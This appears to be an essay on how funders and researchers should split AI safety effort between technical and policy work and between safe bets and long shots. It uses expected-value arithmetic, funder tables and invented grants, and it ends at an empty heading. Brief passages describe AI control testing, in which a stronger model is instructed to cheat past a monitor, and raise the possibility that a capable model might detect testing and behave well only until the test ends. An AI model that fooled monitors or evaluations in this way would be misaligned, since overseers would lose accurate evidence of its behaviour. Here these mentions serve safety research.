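# Safe bets and long shots: how to allocate AI safety effort

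## The choice that funders and researchers face

AI safety is the effort to reduce the harm that advanced artificial intelligence could cause, from criminals using AI to design a pathogen to people losing control of systems that pursue their own goals. AI companies and governments fund part of this effort, and private philanthropy funds much of the rest. Technical and policy projects compete for this money. Technical work is research on making AI systems behave as intended and on checking that they do. Policy work is governance research, advocacy, and drafting and passing laws or agreements on AI. Both include some projects that will very likely achieve something modest and others that will probably fail but could matter enormously if they succeeded.

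A funder has to decide how to divide a budget, and one grantmaker may control a large part of it. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post by staff of the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, a new AI grantmaker there would likely direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. That is enough to pay dozens or hundreds of people. If half the grants achieve nothing, the funder still has the results of the other half and a new budget the next year.

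A researcher can't effectively divide her career between two kinds of work that each take years to learn. Someone who has just finished a doctorate in machine learning, for example, might have to choose between joining a laboratory that tests AI models and retraining for a job advising legislators. She can switch later, and some grants cover part of the cost. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of funders from a platform for public grantmaking, counts 95 grants worth about $5.7 million from the training organisation BlueDot Impact to people moving into AI safety or biosecurity full time. But funding can disappear faster than a person can retrain. In 2022 some people left their jobs to work on AI safety, relying on grants from the FTX Future Fund, which the founders of a cryptocurrency exchange financed. The exchange collapsed that November, and the grants stopped.

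### Technical work and policy work

Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory, is a current example of technical work. It studies AI control, meaning safety procedures that should hold even if the AI model is actively trying to get around them. In one procedure, a weaker model that the developers trust reads what a stronger model writes and passes anything suspicious to a person. To test this, the researchers instruct the stronger model to cheat and measure how often the cheating gets through. Coefficient Giving's head of AI safety and biosecurity wrote in a September 2026 post, *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, that two of the funder's grantmakers had recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years.

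In policy work, for example, a think tank called the Institute for Law & AI studies how existing and proposed law bears on advanced AI. Its European Union team is supported by the Astralis Foundation, a British non-profit. Manifund reports that the foundation pools gifts from well over a dozen donors and accepts nothing from the major AI companies or their employees. Such a team's legal analysis changes how anyone builds AI only if officials, legislators or courts take it up.

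The two fields overlap. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists, under policy research, grants to the think tanks RAND and the Center for a New American Security for work on on-chip enforcement, which means building mechanisms into AI chips that enforce rules on their use. Designing such a mechanism is engineering, but it is of little use without a law or treaty to enforce. Large funders also tend to want both kinds of work. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a grant programme at the OpenAI Foundation, recalls in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the company's early team thought a good outcome depended primarily on solving the technical problem of alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend). He now calls that "only one part of the puzzle". Very few people propose abolishing either field, so the question is usually where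 the next dollar or working year should go.

### Expected value, variance and marginal effect

The usual way to compare uncertain projects is by expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, and add up the results. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, the funder's account of why it backs projects that may well fail, explains the idea with two imaginary grants of $1 million. The first would certainly prevent exactly 500 premature deaths. The second has a 90% chance of accomplishing nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths. The sums are short:

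- Certain grant: 1 × 500 = 500 deaths prevented.
- Risky grant: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5,000 = 500 deaths prevented.

Coefficient would regard the two as equally promising, and says that it has no inherent preference for low-risk or high-risk giving.

The two grants differ in variance, which measures how widely the possible results spread around the expected value. It is the average of each outcome's squared distance from the expected value, weighted by probability. The certain grant has a variance of zero. The risky grant has a 90% chance of achieving nothing, which is 500 below the expected value, and a 10% chance of a result 4,500 above it. Its variance is therefore 0.9 × 500² + 0.1 × 4,500², or 2,250,000. The square root of that, the standard deviation, is 1,500 deaths, three times the expected value.

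(Nobody choosing among AI safety projects has numbers this clean. Coefficient Giving concedes that it cannot calculate expected value precisely, and suspects that its own estimates err towards optimism.)

Both calculations leave out what everyone else is doing. Marginal effect is the difference that one more dollar, or one more person, makes given the money and people already at work. Suppose another foundation would have paid for the certain grant anyway. Then the 500 people live in either case, and the funder's grant frees $1 million of the other foundation's budget. The value of the grant is the value of whatever that foundation buys with the money. Similarly, the researcher's decision to turn down a post matters little if an equally able candidate takes it, but a good deal if the post stays empty for a year. For both people, the number worth estimating is the expected value of their marginal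 effect, which can be far from the average achievement of the field they join.

The value of a grant can also depend on who gives it. Coefficient Giving argued in 2025 that a policy group's funding sources affect its standing, so a conservative organisation gains from having conservative donors and a group working on European law gains from having visibly European ones. Many of Coefficient's grantees across AI safety also want less than half of their income to come from any one source, so a dollar from a new donor can allow them to accept roughly another dollar from Good Ventures, the foundation that provides most of Coefficient's money. For these and other reasons, Coefficient estimated that it could typically point outside donors to options 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' own marginal spending on AI safety. The estimate comes from a post meant to recruit more donors, and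 it covers technical and policy grants together.

### Who allocates the money

The 13 funders in Manifund's table, last updated on November 1, 2026, range from a $1 billion programme to funds of a few million dollars. Many of the entries are, by its own account, best guesses from public information. The six largest are these:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What the 2026 figure rests on |
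|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | The funder's own plan |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | A target on a hiring page that Longview has since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | The funder's own upper limit, for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100M | A target in a job posting |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | The outcome of its main grant round |

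Longview advises wealthy donors, and Macroscopic is a Swiss non-profit. The table totals about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, with some double counting because a few of these organisations fund one another. Coefficient accounts for roughly 70% of the 2025 total and a little over half of 2026's.

Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Coefficient says it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August alone. It describes these totals as covering technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations). It does not mention policy, though it has a policy team in Washington. Its 2025 total is lower than Manifund's $409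 million in the table, which is the sum of two public grant lists, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks more broadly. Neither figure is broken down into technical work and policy. The Next Web reports that Coefficient's giving across all causes will total $2 billion in 2026, about half of which is a one-off allocation to global health charities, separate from the $1 billion for AI.

Some individual bets are now very big. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That is nearly half of the total that Coefficient reports committing in 2025.

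The Survival and Flourishing Fund instead has a panel of part-time recommenders propose grants, which the funders behind it pay for. For years the only such funder was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, whose priorities include restrictions on AI such as liability laws, off-switches and the certification of data centres. The fund's main round for 2026 recommended $63.13 million across 115 grants, compared with an advance estimate of $14–28 million. Manifund reports that Tallinn is paying $34.10 million of this and a second funder $29.03 million. The second funder is Moskovitz, so the money comes from fewer sources than the list of organisations suggests. The fund also supports causes other than AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, an outside tally of the previous year's round, put the AI share at 86%.

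The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has by far the largest reserves and the shortest record. At the end of 2025 its interests in the company were worth about $167 billion (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). It gave away about $41 million that year, none of it for AI safety by Manifund's count. *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) promised at least $1 billion over the following year for all the foundation's work, including medical research and community programmes. Zaremba wrote in June that his programme was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as the safety of AI models. Manifund extrapolated its $250 million figure from statements like these, and by November the foundation had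 not published a list of the grants. But in December the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) that the foundation had approved $1 billion in commitments over eight months and had already paid out several hundred million dollars.

The gifts that people expect from the staff of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, are the least certain of all. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting*, a post on Manifund's essay prize from the first half of 2026, quotes an estimate that each holds just over 1.8% of the company, which made the pledges worth $37.8 billion in total at the valuation of the time. The valuation has since risen several times over. In November, Інше ТВ's *ШІ-гіганта OpenAI оцінили у $1,25 трлн* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg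 report that prospective investors were discussing $1.2–1.3 trillion. At that valuation, the pledges would be worth $120–130 billion if the founders' stakes have not shrunk. But the stakes are shares in a private company, and the pledges are for philanthropy in general.

In a broader estimate, reported in Smith's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026), Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe reckoned that if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public in 2026, they would create some $370 billion in new philanthropic assets, or around $40 billion a year in giving if donors spent a tenth annually. OpenAI has since delayed its share sale, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), and Anthropic had not yet held its own in early November. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive,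 told Smith that they had "basically no idea" how much of the money would reach his organisation, because the donors are a collection of individuals.

The prospect already affects decisions. Coefficient Giving is expanding organisations now so that they can use later money well. Its reason is that hiring and planning take time. It also says that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own main limit is staff time. If so, an able researcher may now be harder to replace than another million dollars.

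### The claim that one field is the surer bet

People who have to choose under these conditions often follow the simple rule of preferring the surer bet. Some favour technical work because a research team can finish its experiments and publish a usable method whatever a legislature does. Others favour policy work because nobody knows whether alignment is solvable, whereas governments have regulated dangerous industries before. Each camp can find support in the disappointments that Coefficient Giving lists from its own grantmaking outside AI. After COVID-19 it paid for advocacy on pandemic preparedness, but despite early momentum lawmakers never authorised most of the proposed funding. In science, many of the projects it funded completed their research without moving their field forward.

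Some donors also favour policy work because they think lobbying is short of money, since American private foundations face legal limits on funding it. This argument is about how much an additional donation would achieve, so it could be right even if lobbying were much the riskier option.

Some people favor technical work because they think it is the surer bet, and others favor policy work for the same reason. They disagree about which field is more likely to succeed, but both groups assume, usually without arguing for it, that a greater likelihood of success is a reason to prefer a field.

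## Four things a "safe bet" can mean

A supporter of technical work might call it safe because a research team is likely to finish its experiments whatever a legislature does. A supporter of policy work might call it safe because governments have regulated dangerous industries before, which gives some evidence about the odds. Both can be right, since one means the chance of completing a project and the other means the evidence for estimating the odds.

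Funders mix up the meanings too. EA Funds, which pools donations and has fund managers recommend the grants, distinguishes the risk that a grant has little or no impact from the risk that it does significant harm. Its labels of low, medium and high risk are supposed to cover only the chance of little or no impact. But it then defines a low-risk grant as one that has a solid evidence base and that experienced charity evaluators have vetted. Solid evidence can just as well establish that something rarely works. (The odds of a lottery ticket are extremely well documented.)

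### The definitions

Let X be the amount by which a grant lowers the probability of a catastrophe from AI, compared with what would have happened without the grant. If the grant raises the probability, X is negative. A safe bet can then be any of these:

1. Likely to work: there is a high probability that X is above zero by enough to matter.
2. Unlikely to harm: there is a low probability that X is below zero.
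3. Well evidenced: good evidence supports the estimates of those probabilities, and more research would probably not change them much.
4. Widely useful: if the project achieves its goal, X is above zero in many different scenarios, for example both where AI advances quickly and where it advances slowly.

None of these is the same as low variance, which is what economists usually mean by low risk. A grant that is certain to achieve nothing has zero variance, and so does one that is certain to do a fixed amount of damage. A project that is certain to help, but by an amount that could be tiny or enormous, has high variance.

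A comparison of two coins shows the difference between good evidence and low variance. *Credal resilience*, a reference entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, describes coin A, which someone has flipped thousands of times and found fair, and coin B, which may be biased in an unknown direction. The reasonable estimate for heads is 50% for both, so a $10 bet on heads has the same expected value and variance with either coin, but only coin A's odds are backed by good evidence. If each coin then lands heads four times in a row, the estimate for coin B should go up, while the estimate for coin A should hardly move.

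The philosopher Lara Buchak draws the same distinction between people's attitudes in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* (2023). An attitude to risk concerns how much weight to give an outcome whose probability is known, and an attitude to ambiguity concerns what to do when the probability itself is uncertain. The two can occur in any combination, so a funder can consistently like long shots and dislike unknown odds.

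To report how good the evidence is, Lewis (2023), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, recommends giving an uncertain estimate as 0.37 rather than "roughly 0.4" and adding, for instance, that an hour's thought might move it up or down by a factor of two.

Usefulness across scenarios is measured by counting the scenarios in which a project does well. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how RAND researchers tested a Californian water agency's plan against 200 sets of assumptions about the climate, future costs and the agency's ability to carry out the plan. In 120 of them, the plan cost at least 20% more than the best estimate. The chance of such an overrun is 60% only if the 200 cases are equally likely. A project that helps in every scenario can also have high variance, because it may help a hundred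 times more in one scenario than in another.

### Four invented grants

Suppose a funder can afford one of four grants, all costing the same. The grants and all the numbers below are invented. One unit of effect is a one-in-a-million reduction in the probability of a catastrophe from AI, and harm, where it happens, always subtracts 20 units. The eight equally likely scenarios combine the answers to three questions: whether dangerously capable AI arrives soon or late, whether alignment is easy or hard, and whether few or many companies can build such AI. The evidence column gives the factor by which a year of study might raise or lower the probability of effect.

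| Invented grant | Probability of effect | Size of effect | Probability of harm | Quality of evidence | Range of scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool for testing models | 45% | 10 units | 10% | Fair (factor of 1.5) | 4 of 8 |
| Speculative theory of alignment | 2% | 400 units | 1% | Very poor (factor of 10) | 2 of 8 |
| Bill requiring incident reports | 30% | 25 units | 5% | Good (factor of 1.2) | 4 of 8 |
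| Campaign for an international moratorium | 3% | 300 units | 15% | Poor (factor of 5) | 6 of 8 |

The testing tool suits today's models, so it helps only if dangerous AI arrives soon. It does harm if companies treat a clean result as proof of safety. The theory takes years to develop and matters only if alignment is hard, so it helps in just two scenarios. The bill works while there are few companies to watch, and the evidence about its odds comes from similar laws in other industries. A moratorium that governments agreed on and kept to would help in every scenario except the two in which alignment is easy and few companies can build the AI. But a failed campaign for one might turn politicians against milder rules.

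The tool is the most likely to work, the theory is the least likely to do harm, the bill has the best evidence, and the moratorium is useful in the most scenarios. Each is therefore the safest bet in one sense, though the theory is the least safe in the other three. With different numbers, a single grant could be the safest in all four senses, but the definitions don't guarantee that.

Ranking the grants by variance doesn't help us choose between the senses of "safe bet". The standard deviations are about 9 units for the tool, 13 for the bill, 52 for the moratorium and 56 for the theory, so the theory has the widest spread of results even though it is the least likely to do harm.

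People often describe risky projects as though these properties always occurred together. For example, Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* compares a "risky" and a "conservative" project for reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad). The risky project is less likely to have any impact, its impact is less certain to be good, and its expected effect is larger. This is a reasonable contrast to model, but a project can easily have one of these features without the others.

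ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* keeps them apart. The fund, which makes grants to reduce risks from AI, accepts a high risk of failure if success would be valuable enough. Its example is a niche policy proposal that governments may ignore completely or that may influence them a great deal. But it tries to screen out grants with too high a chance of serious harm, such as work that speeds up AI progress or makes dangerous AI look safe. It is looking for projects that are unlikely to harm, whether or not they are likely to work. (Bets that can do harm need more care than this in an expected-value calculation.)

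### Harmless because nobody notices

The theory's 1% probability of harm is low partly because, 97% of the time, the theory has no effect, most likely because hardly anyone reads it. If it does have an effect, the probability that the effect is harmful is 1% divided by 3%, or about 33%. The same calculation gives 14% for the bill, 18% for the tool and 83% for the moratorium, so the theory goes from the least likely of the four to do harm to the third least likely.

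The funder should use the 1% figure to decide on this grant, since that is the actual chance of doing damage. The 33% matters if the funder later wants to pay for courses that teach the theory to AI developers. A project that is safe only because nobody notices it will not stay safe if it does well. With more readers, it is more likely that someone uses the theory to make AI safer, but also that someone uses it to build more capable AI sooner.

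### Evidence about today's models

Suppose the testing tool catches 950 of 1,000 faults that researchers have planted in current models. That is a 95% detection rate with a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, which is stronger evidence than most grants have. But a more capable system might have different kinds of faults, or recognise that it is being tested and behave well until the test is over. The 1,000 trials may therefore be only weak evidence of how well the tool would work on such a system.

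Redwood Research's tests of AI control have a similar limit. They measure how well the monitor handles a current model's attempts to cheat, so the researchers still have to argue that the result will carry over to later models.

A project can therefore be well evidenced only with respect to a particular claim. This also applies to charities outside AI. GitLab Foundation's *Risk Assessment and Management* separates "execution risk" from "evidence risk", the possibility that there isn't enough data to support a grantee's claims about how much, how widely or how durably it will raise people's earnings. The testing tool had an excellent trial but lacks evidence of durability, so its evidence is only fair in the table.

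### Success on the project's own terms

A project succeeds on its own terms if it does what its proposal promised, such as producing a working tool or getting a bill passed into law. It can do this without reducing the risk of a catastrophe. For example, competent engineers could almost certainly build a tool that measures how politely chatbots decline requests, but it would make no difference to catastrophic risk. If "likely to work" meant only "likely to succeed on its own terms", this tool would be one of the safest bets in AI safety.

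The definition therefore refers to the probability of a catastrophe and requires an effect big enough to matter. Without some minimum, almost every project would qualify, because even hiring one research assistant has some effect. Each funder sets its own minimum, so two funders who agree on all the facts can still disagree about which grant is more likely to work if their minimums differ.

For the invented grants, the probability of effect is the probability of success multiplied by the share of scenarios in which success would help:

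- Testing tool: 90% × 4/8 = 45%.
- Theory of alignment: 8% × 2/8 = 2%.
- Incident-report bill: 60% × 4/8 = 30%.
- Moratorium campaign: 4% × 6/8 = 3%.

The theory is twice as likely as the moratorium campaign to succeed, but less likely to reduce the risk. (This leaves out the good that a failed project can do. A bill that never passes might still persuade companies to start reporting incidents voluntarily.)

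California has a law like the one the invented bill would create. Its Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires companies that develop the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents. *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a page from the governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), links to a portal where they can do so confidentially. Anyone who spent years trying to get such a law passed has succeeded.

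Its effect on risk is much harder to judge. According to CalMatters (2025), members of the public cannot obtain the reports through records requests. The reports go to the state legislature and the governor, and even those copies may leave out whatever a company considers a trade secret. Starting in 2027, the office will also produce its own report on the incidents. Confidentiality may make companies and their employees more willing to report, but fewer outside experts will be able to notice a pattern. For the law to prevent a catastrophe, somebody who reads the reports has to recognise a danger and get a company or a government to act on it. We can infer little from the law's passage about how likely that is.

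The argument for technical work has the same gap. A research team may well be able to finish its experiments whatever a legislature does, but that shows only that the project is likely to succeed.

### What counts towards expected value

Someone who cares only about expected value has no use for low variance, but does need some of the information behind the four senses. With harm included, the invented grants have these expected values:

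- Testing tool: 45% × 10 − 10% × 20 = 2.5 units.
- Theory of alignment: 2% × 400 − 1% × 20 = 7.8 units.
- Incident-report bill: 30% × 25 − 5% × 20 = 6.5 units.
- Moratorium campaign: 3% × 300 − 15% × 20 = 6 units.

The grant that is likeliest to work has the lowest expected value. The probability of an effect matters only in combination with its size.

The probability of harm counts in the same way, but with a minus sign. Including it moves the moratorium campaign from first place, with 9 units, to third.

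The number of scenarios doesn't count separately, because the probability of effect already includes it. What matters is how likely the scenarios are. If the theory's two scenarios together had a probability of 50% instead of 25%, its expected value would roughly double, to 15.8 units, though it would still be useful in only two of eight. The philosopher Toby Ord reasons like this about writing a book in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. He thinks a book needs about five years to have a real impact, and that there is roughly a one-in-five chance of AI transforming the world before then. The book would be too late in every scenario with fast progress, but it keeps 80% of the expected value it would otherwise have. (Ord adds that the field is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which is a separate reason to favour work that pays off soon.)

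The quality of the evidence is different because it does not appear in the formula. If 2% is the right average over the theory's possible odds, then 2% is the number to use, however shaky the estimate is. Shaky estimates cause trouble when a funder picks the highest of many, since the highest is often an overestimate. But they also leave more to learn. Suppose coin B has either two heads or two tails, and a correct call wins $10. One trial flip reveals which it is and raises the value of the next bet from $5 to $10, while a trial flip of coin A is worth nothing.

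For this reason, poor evidence can even count in favour of a small first grant. ARM Fund says its team, then at another fund, was the first to pay for Robert Miles's videos explaining AI safety, when other funders doubted the value of such work. The team made the grant partly to find out whether the approach could have an impact. It now considers the grant one of its better ones and has continued to fund him.

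## The expected-value case for long shots

Of the four invented grants, the speculative theory of alignment has the highest expected value, though it has only a 2% chance of having any effect. In hits-based giving, a funder backs many such long shots and expects a few successes to account for most of the good it does. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, defended this policy in a 2016 essay. It was willing to support work that was more than 90% likely to fail if the expected value was high enough, and it suspected that much of the best philanthropy is likely to fail.

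Expected value alone doesn't favour long shots, since a certain result and an unlikely one can come out equal. A funder who wants to get from one to the other needs some claims about the world, and the essay and Coefficient Giving's current page rely on roughly these four:

1. The value of projects is heavy-tailed, so a few of them do a large share of the good.
2. A well-informed funder can recognise some promising long shots in advance.
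3. Cautious funders pass such projects over, so good ones are still available.
4. A large funder can absorb the failures.

The current page is milder than the essay. It expects some grants to have no impact, many to do about as well as predicted, and a few to do a disproportionate share of the good. It also concedes that uncertainty can be a practical reason to prefer a lower-risk grant even when a riskier one has the higher expected value on paper, partly because failed bets can have real costs. (Its other reason, that estimates tend to be optimistic, is related to the optimizer's curse.)

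### When one grant in twenty pays for the rest

Suppose that $1 million spent on a reliable project always does one unit of good. A long shot costs the same and has a 5% chance of success. Twenty long shots will produce one success on average, so that success has to be worth at least 20 units to match 20 reliable grants. If it is worth 30, the long shots are the better buy:

- Twenty reliable grants: 20 × 1 = 20 units.
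- Twenty long shots: 20 × 5% × 30 = 30 units on average.

The funder may still end up with nothing. The probability that all 20 long shots fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. More grants make a total failure less likely:

| Number of grants | Chance that every long shot fails | Chance that the long shots beat the same number of reliable grants |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 64% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 74% |
| 1,000 | Practically zero | 99% |

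The table assumes that the grants succeed or fail independently. If they all depend on one premise, such as alignment being hard, they may fail together.

A big budget therefore makes the result more predictable, but each long shot is still worth 1.5 units on average, whether the funder makes one such grant or a thousand. A researcher who can make only three of these bets in her career has an 86% chance of never seeing a success, yet each bet has the same expected value as one of the funder's. So the claim that a large funder can absorb failures is relevant to a practical worry, that donors or staff might give up before a success arrives, but it isn't really part of the expected-value argument.

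A big portfolio does help a funder find out whether its policy works. Suppose the true chance of success is 2% instead of 5%. Each long shot is then worth only 0.6 units, less than a reliable grant. But 20 straight failures would be weak evidence of the mistake, because they have a probability of 67% at the lower success rate and 36% at the higher one. A run of 100 failures is much stronger evidence, because the probabilities are 13% and 0.6%. A funder that makes a dozen grants a year would need more than eight years to make 100, so it could spend most of a decade on bad long shots without clear evidence that anything was wrong.

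### How unequal are projects?

Open Philanthropy's essay and Coefficient Giving's current page both use historical successes in philanthropy to argue that a portfolio with one such success and many failures would still have done very well for its cost. Both cite the Rockefeller Foundation, which funded the agricultural research that led to the Green Revolution and is said to have saved around a billion people from starvation. Both also cite Katharine McCormick, who funded the early research behind the contraceptive pill. The essay's third example is the money American conservatives put into changing the legal profession, while the current page instead uses the March of Dimes, which funded Jonas Salk's polio vaccine.

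These are famous successes that somebody picked out after the fact. To judge whether the policy worked, we would need to know how many similar projects failed, and neither text gives that number. In a footnote, Open Philanthropy acknowledges that survivorship bias is possible but replies that the pool was small, since each of these philanthropists would probably have been on a fairly short list of the most prominent ones interested in their issue. This helps a bit, but the issues were famous successes too, and a foundation as big as Rockefeller's also made a great many other grants. We can tell from the stories that enormous successes are possible, but not how often a funder should expect one.

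Global health has better data. *High-risk high-reward philanthropy*, a blog post that applies ideas from venture capital to giving, cites an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord in which the most effective health intervention does 60 times as much good per dollar as the median one. This heavy tail does not support long shots, because researchers have already measured these interventions and a donor can fund the best of them. A heavy tail favours long shots only if the best options are hard to identify before someone tries them.

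The same post describes a 2018 analysis in which Rethink Priorities compared the cost-effectiveness of developing seven vaccines with that of the Against Malaria Foundation, a bednet charity backed by strong evidence. Some vaccine programmes were more cost-effective, but only by a factor of about 2 on the main assumptions, or up to 30 if the smallpox vaccine was credited with complete eradication. Four of the seven were considerably worse than bednets, and a vaccine for widespread Ebola was 40 times worse. If only one long shot in twenty succeeds, a success worth twice as much as the reliable option doesn't make up for the other nineteen.

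AI safety has no equivalent of bednets to compare projects with, so the evidence is more indirect and partly theoretical. Kokotajlo and Oprea (2020) point out in *Counterproductive Altruism* that a project's effectiveness is usually the product of many independent factors. For a safety technique, these might be how many developers adopt it, how long they keep using it and how much risk it removes each year. If each of these three factors can differ tenfold between projects, the results can differ a thousandfold. Citations in science, which can at least be counted, follow a similar pattern. Technical work on AI safety is research, so projects probably also differ greatly in their influence on other researchers, but a widely cited paper doesn't necessarily reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

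### Manifund's best grants

Manifund has looked for hits among AI safety grants. Since 2023 it has given individuals budgets to grant at their own discretion, which it calls regranting. In August 2023 four of them gave $143,000 to help start Timaeus, an alignment research group. Timaeus later merged into Resolution, which received Coefficient's $160 million grant.

Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* values the early money as if it had bought shares in a start-up. It credits 20% of the $160 million, or $32 million, to Timaeus, which is about 53 times the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023. At that multiple, the $143,000 "would have grown" to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had spent on regranting in total.

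The 20% is a guess. Manifund considers it low because about half of Resolution's founding team seems to have come from Timaeus. At 10%, the stake would be worth $3.8 million and no longer cover the whole programme. The break-even share is about 14%.

I would worry more about the unit than about the percentage, if the aim is to reduce risk.

The $7.6 million is a share of what another funder, Coefficient, later decided to spend on Resolution. Coefficient announced that grant in July 2026, so it is too early to know what Resolution will achieve. If Coefficient overestimated Resolution, the calculation also overestimates Timaeus. Later funding would also be heavy-tailed whatever the projects accomplished, because Coefficient's grants range from $12,000 to $160 million.

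Manifund describes five other top hits. For example, one regrantor spent $7,200 on five weeks of Rob Long's research into AI consciousness. Long went on to found Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and carried out the first officially commissioned welfare evaluations of a frontier model. Another $335,000 went to Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, but Manifund calls this one less exciting because Apollo had already received $2 million from other funders. (Claude helped to choose the list, by ranking the past grants.)

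Manifund argues that because giving is hits-based, a few successes can prove a programme's value. This is true if we know how valuable those successes were and none of the other grants did serious harm. So far, Manifund's hits are good evidence that small early grants can help organisations get started and attract much more money, but weak evidence about how much AI safety grants vary in reducing risk.

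### Can funders recognise a hit in advance?

If nobody could tell good long shots from bad ones, a funder would get the average long shot, and there are good reasons to doubt most of them. Open Philanthropy admitted in 2016 that hits are probably hard to predict and that it didn't know enough about the people behind past hits to say much with confidence. It looked for people with deep knowledge of a field who were very excited about an unusual project, then questioned them about how it might fail. It didn't require strong evidence, expert agreement or a high probability of success.

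Coefficient Giving now names three grants, or groups of grants, that looked risky and turned out well:

- In 2017 it began funding David Baker's laboratory, which wanted to use machine learning to design proteins. Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.
- It was the first major funder of the movement to loosen American zoning rules so that developers can build more homes. The movement has since won reforms in California and New York City.
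- From 2016 it supported campaigns for food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. More than 2,700 companies have made commitments, and Coefficient estimates that these improve the lives of over 250 million birds a year.

It also names some disappointments. It funded work on gene drives, which spread altered genes through a wild population and might stop mosquitoes from carrying malaria. That work has advanced the science but hasn't yet saved lives. The other disappointments are the pandemic-preparedness advocacy and the science projects that changed little.

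Both lists contain research and advocacy, and neither kind of work looks like the better source of hits. None of the examples comes from AI safety. It is also hard to tell how far Coefficient recognised the winners beforehand. Baker was already a leader in his field, so the doubt was about the method. On housing, Coefficient increased its funding after the early activists proved unexpectedly credible. That takes less foresight than picking winners at the start, because a funder can make several small grants and then expand the ones that go well.

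Coefficient asks its staff to forecast the odds of success and tracks the forecasts over time. A published record of these forecasts, including the failures, would be a better test of its judgment than three successes.

### What happened when a funder tolerated failure

Medical research offers a more systematic comparison. In the United States, most academic life scientists depend on grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). These grants typically last three to five years, pay for a specified project and are hard to renew after a failure. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private non-profit, instead appoints scientists for about five years and lets them change direction. Its first review is lenient, and anyone the institute drops receives another two years of funding while they wind down their work.

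Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared 73 scientists the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes in the same fields. The institute hadn't chosen its scientists at random, so the researchers used earlier publications, funding and other characteristics to estimate each person's chance of being appointed. They left out 49 people who had no good match in the other group, gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the appointees, and compared how much each group's output changed.

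On these estimates, appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, the number in the most-cited 5% by 55%, and the number in the most-cited 1% by 97%. If appointees had written more papers of the same quality, all three figures would have been about 39%.

The appointees also published 35% more flops, meaning papers that did worse than their own least-cited paper from before the appointment. Azoulay and colleagues take this as a sign that the scientists were making riskier bets. The increase fits that explanation, but people who write more papers will also write more bad ones. Estimates that use the same method for both put the increase at about 26% for all papers and 31% for flops, so an individual paper was only slightly more likely to flop. The evidence that the programme produced more hits is much stronger than the evidence that it raised the failure rate.

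There are other reasons to interpret this result cautiously. The institute may be good at spotting people who were about to do their best work anyway. Its scientists also had generous budgets, and they did not publish more papers per dollar than NIH-funded researchers. They were all exceptional already, so the same terms might help an ordinary applicant less.

For AI safety, the study supports giving able researchers long and flexible funding more than it supports picking improbable projects, because the institute chose people and let them decide which ideas to try. The appointees also pulled ahead only four or five years after appointment, which would be too late for a funder who expects dangerous AI before then.

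### What cautious funders leave behind

Coefficient Giving argues that an idea with strong evidence, expert consensus and obvious appeal probably has plenty of money already. Governments must justify their spending to voters and companies must satisfy shareholders, but a philanthropist can fund something strange that may take decades. This is plausible, and Baker's trouble raising money for machine learning is an example. But *High-risk high-reward philanthropy* concedes that it has no concrete evidence that other donors avoid risk, and notes that the advantage would disappear if they all stopped doing so.

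Many AI safety funders accept a high risk of failure, including Coefficient (by far the largest), ARM Fund and Manifund's regrantors. A long shot that appeals to this group may therefore have several possible backers. But some long shots are too vague even for a hits-based funder. Coefficient won't fund a project if it can't tell what success would look like, a sensible rule, but one that is hard for an early theory of alignment to meet.

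The lack of other funders is also ambiguous evidence, since they may have been too timid or may have seen a problem. Open Philanthropy warned in 2016 that a funder with only a superficial understanding of a field will tend to pick up projects that others rejected for good reasons.

### The comparison with venture capital

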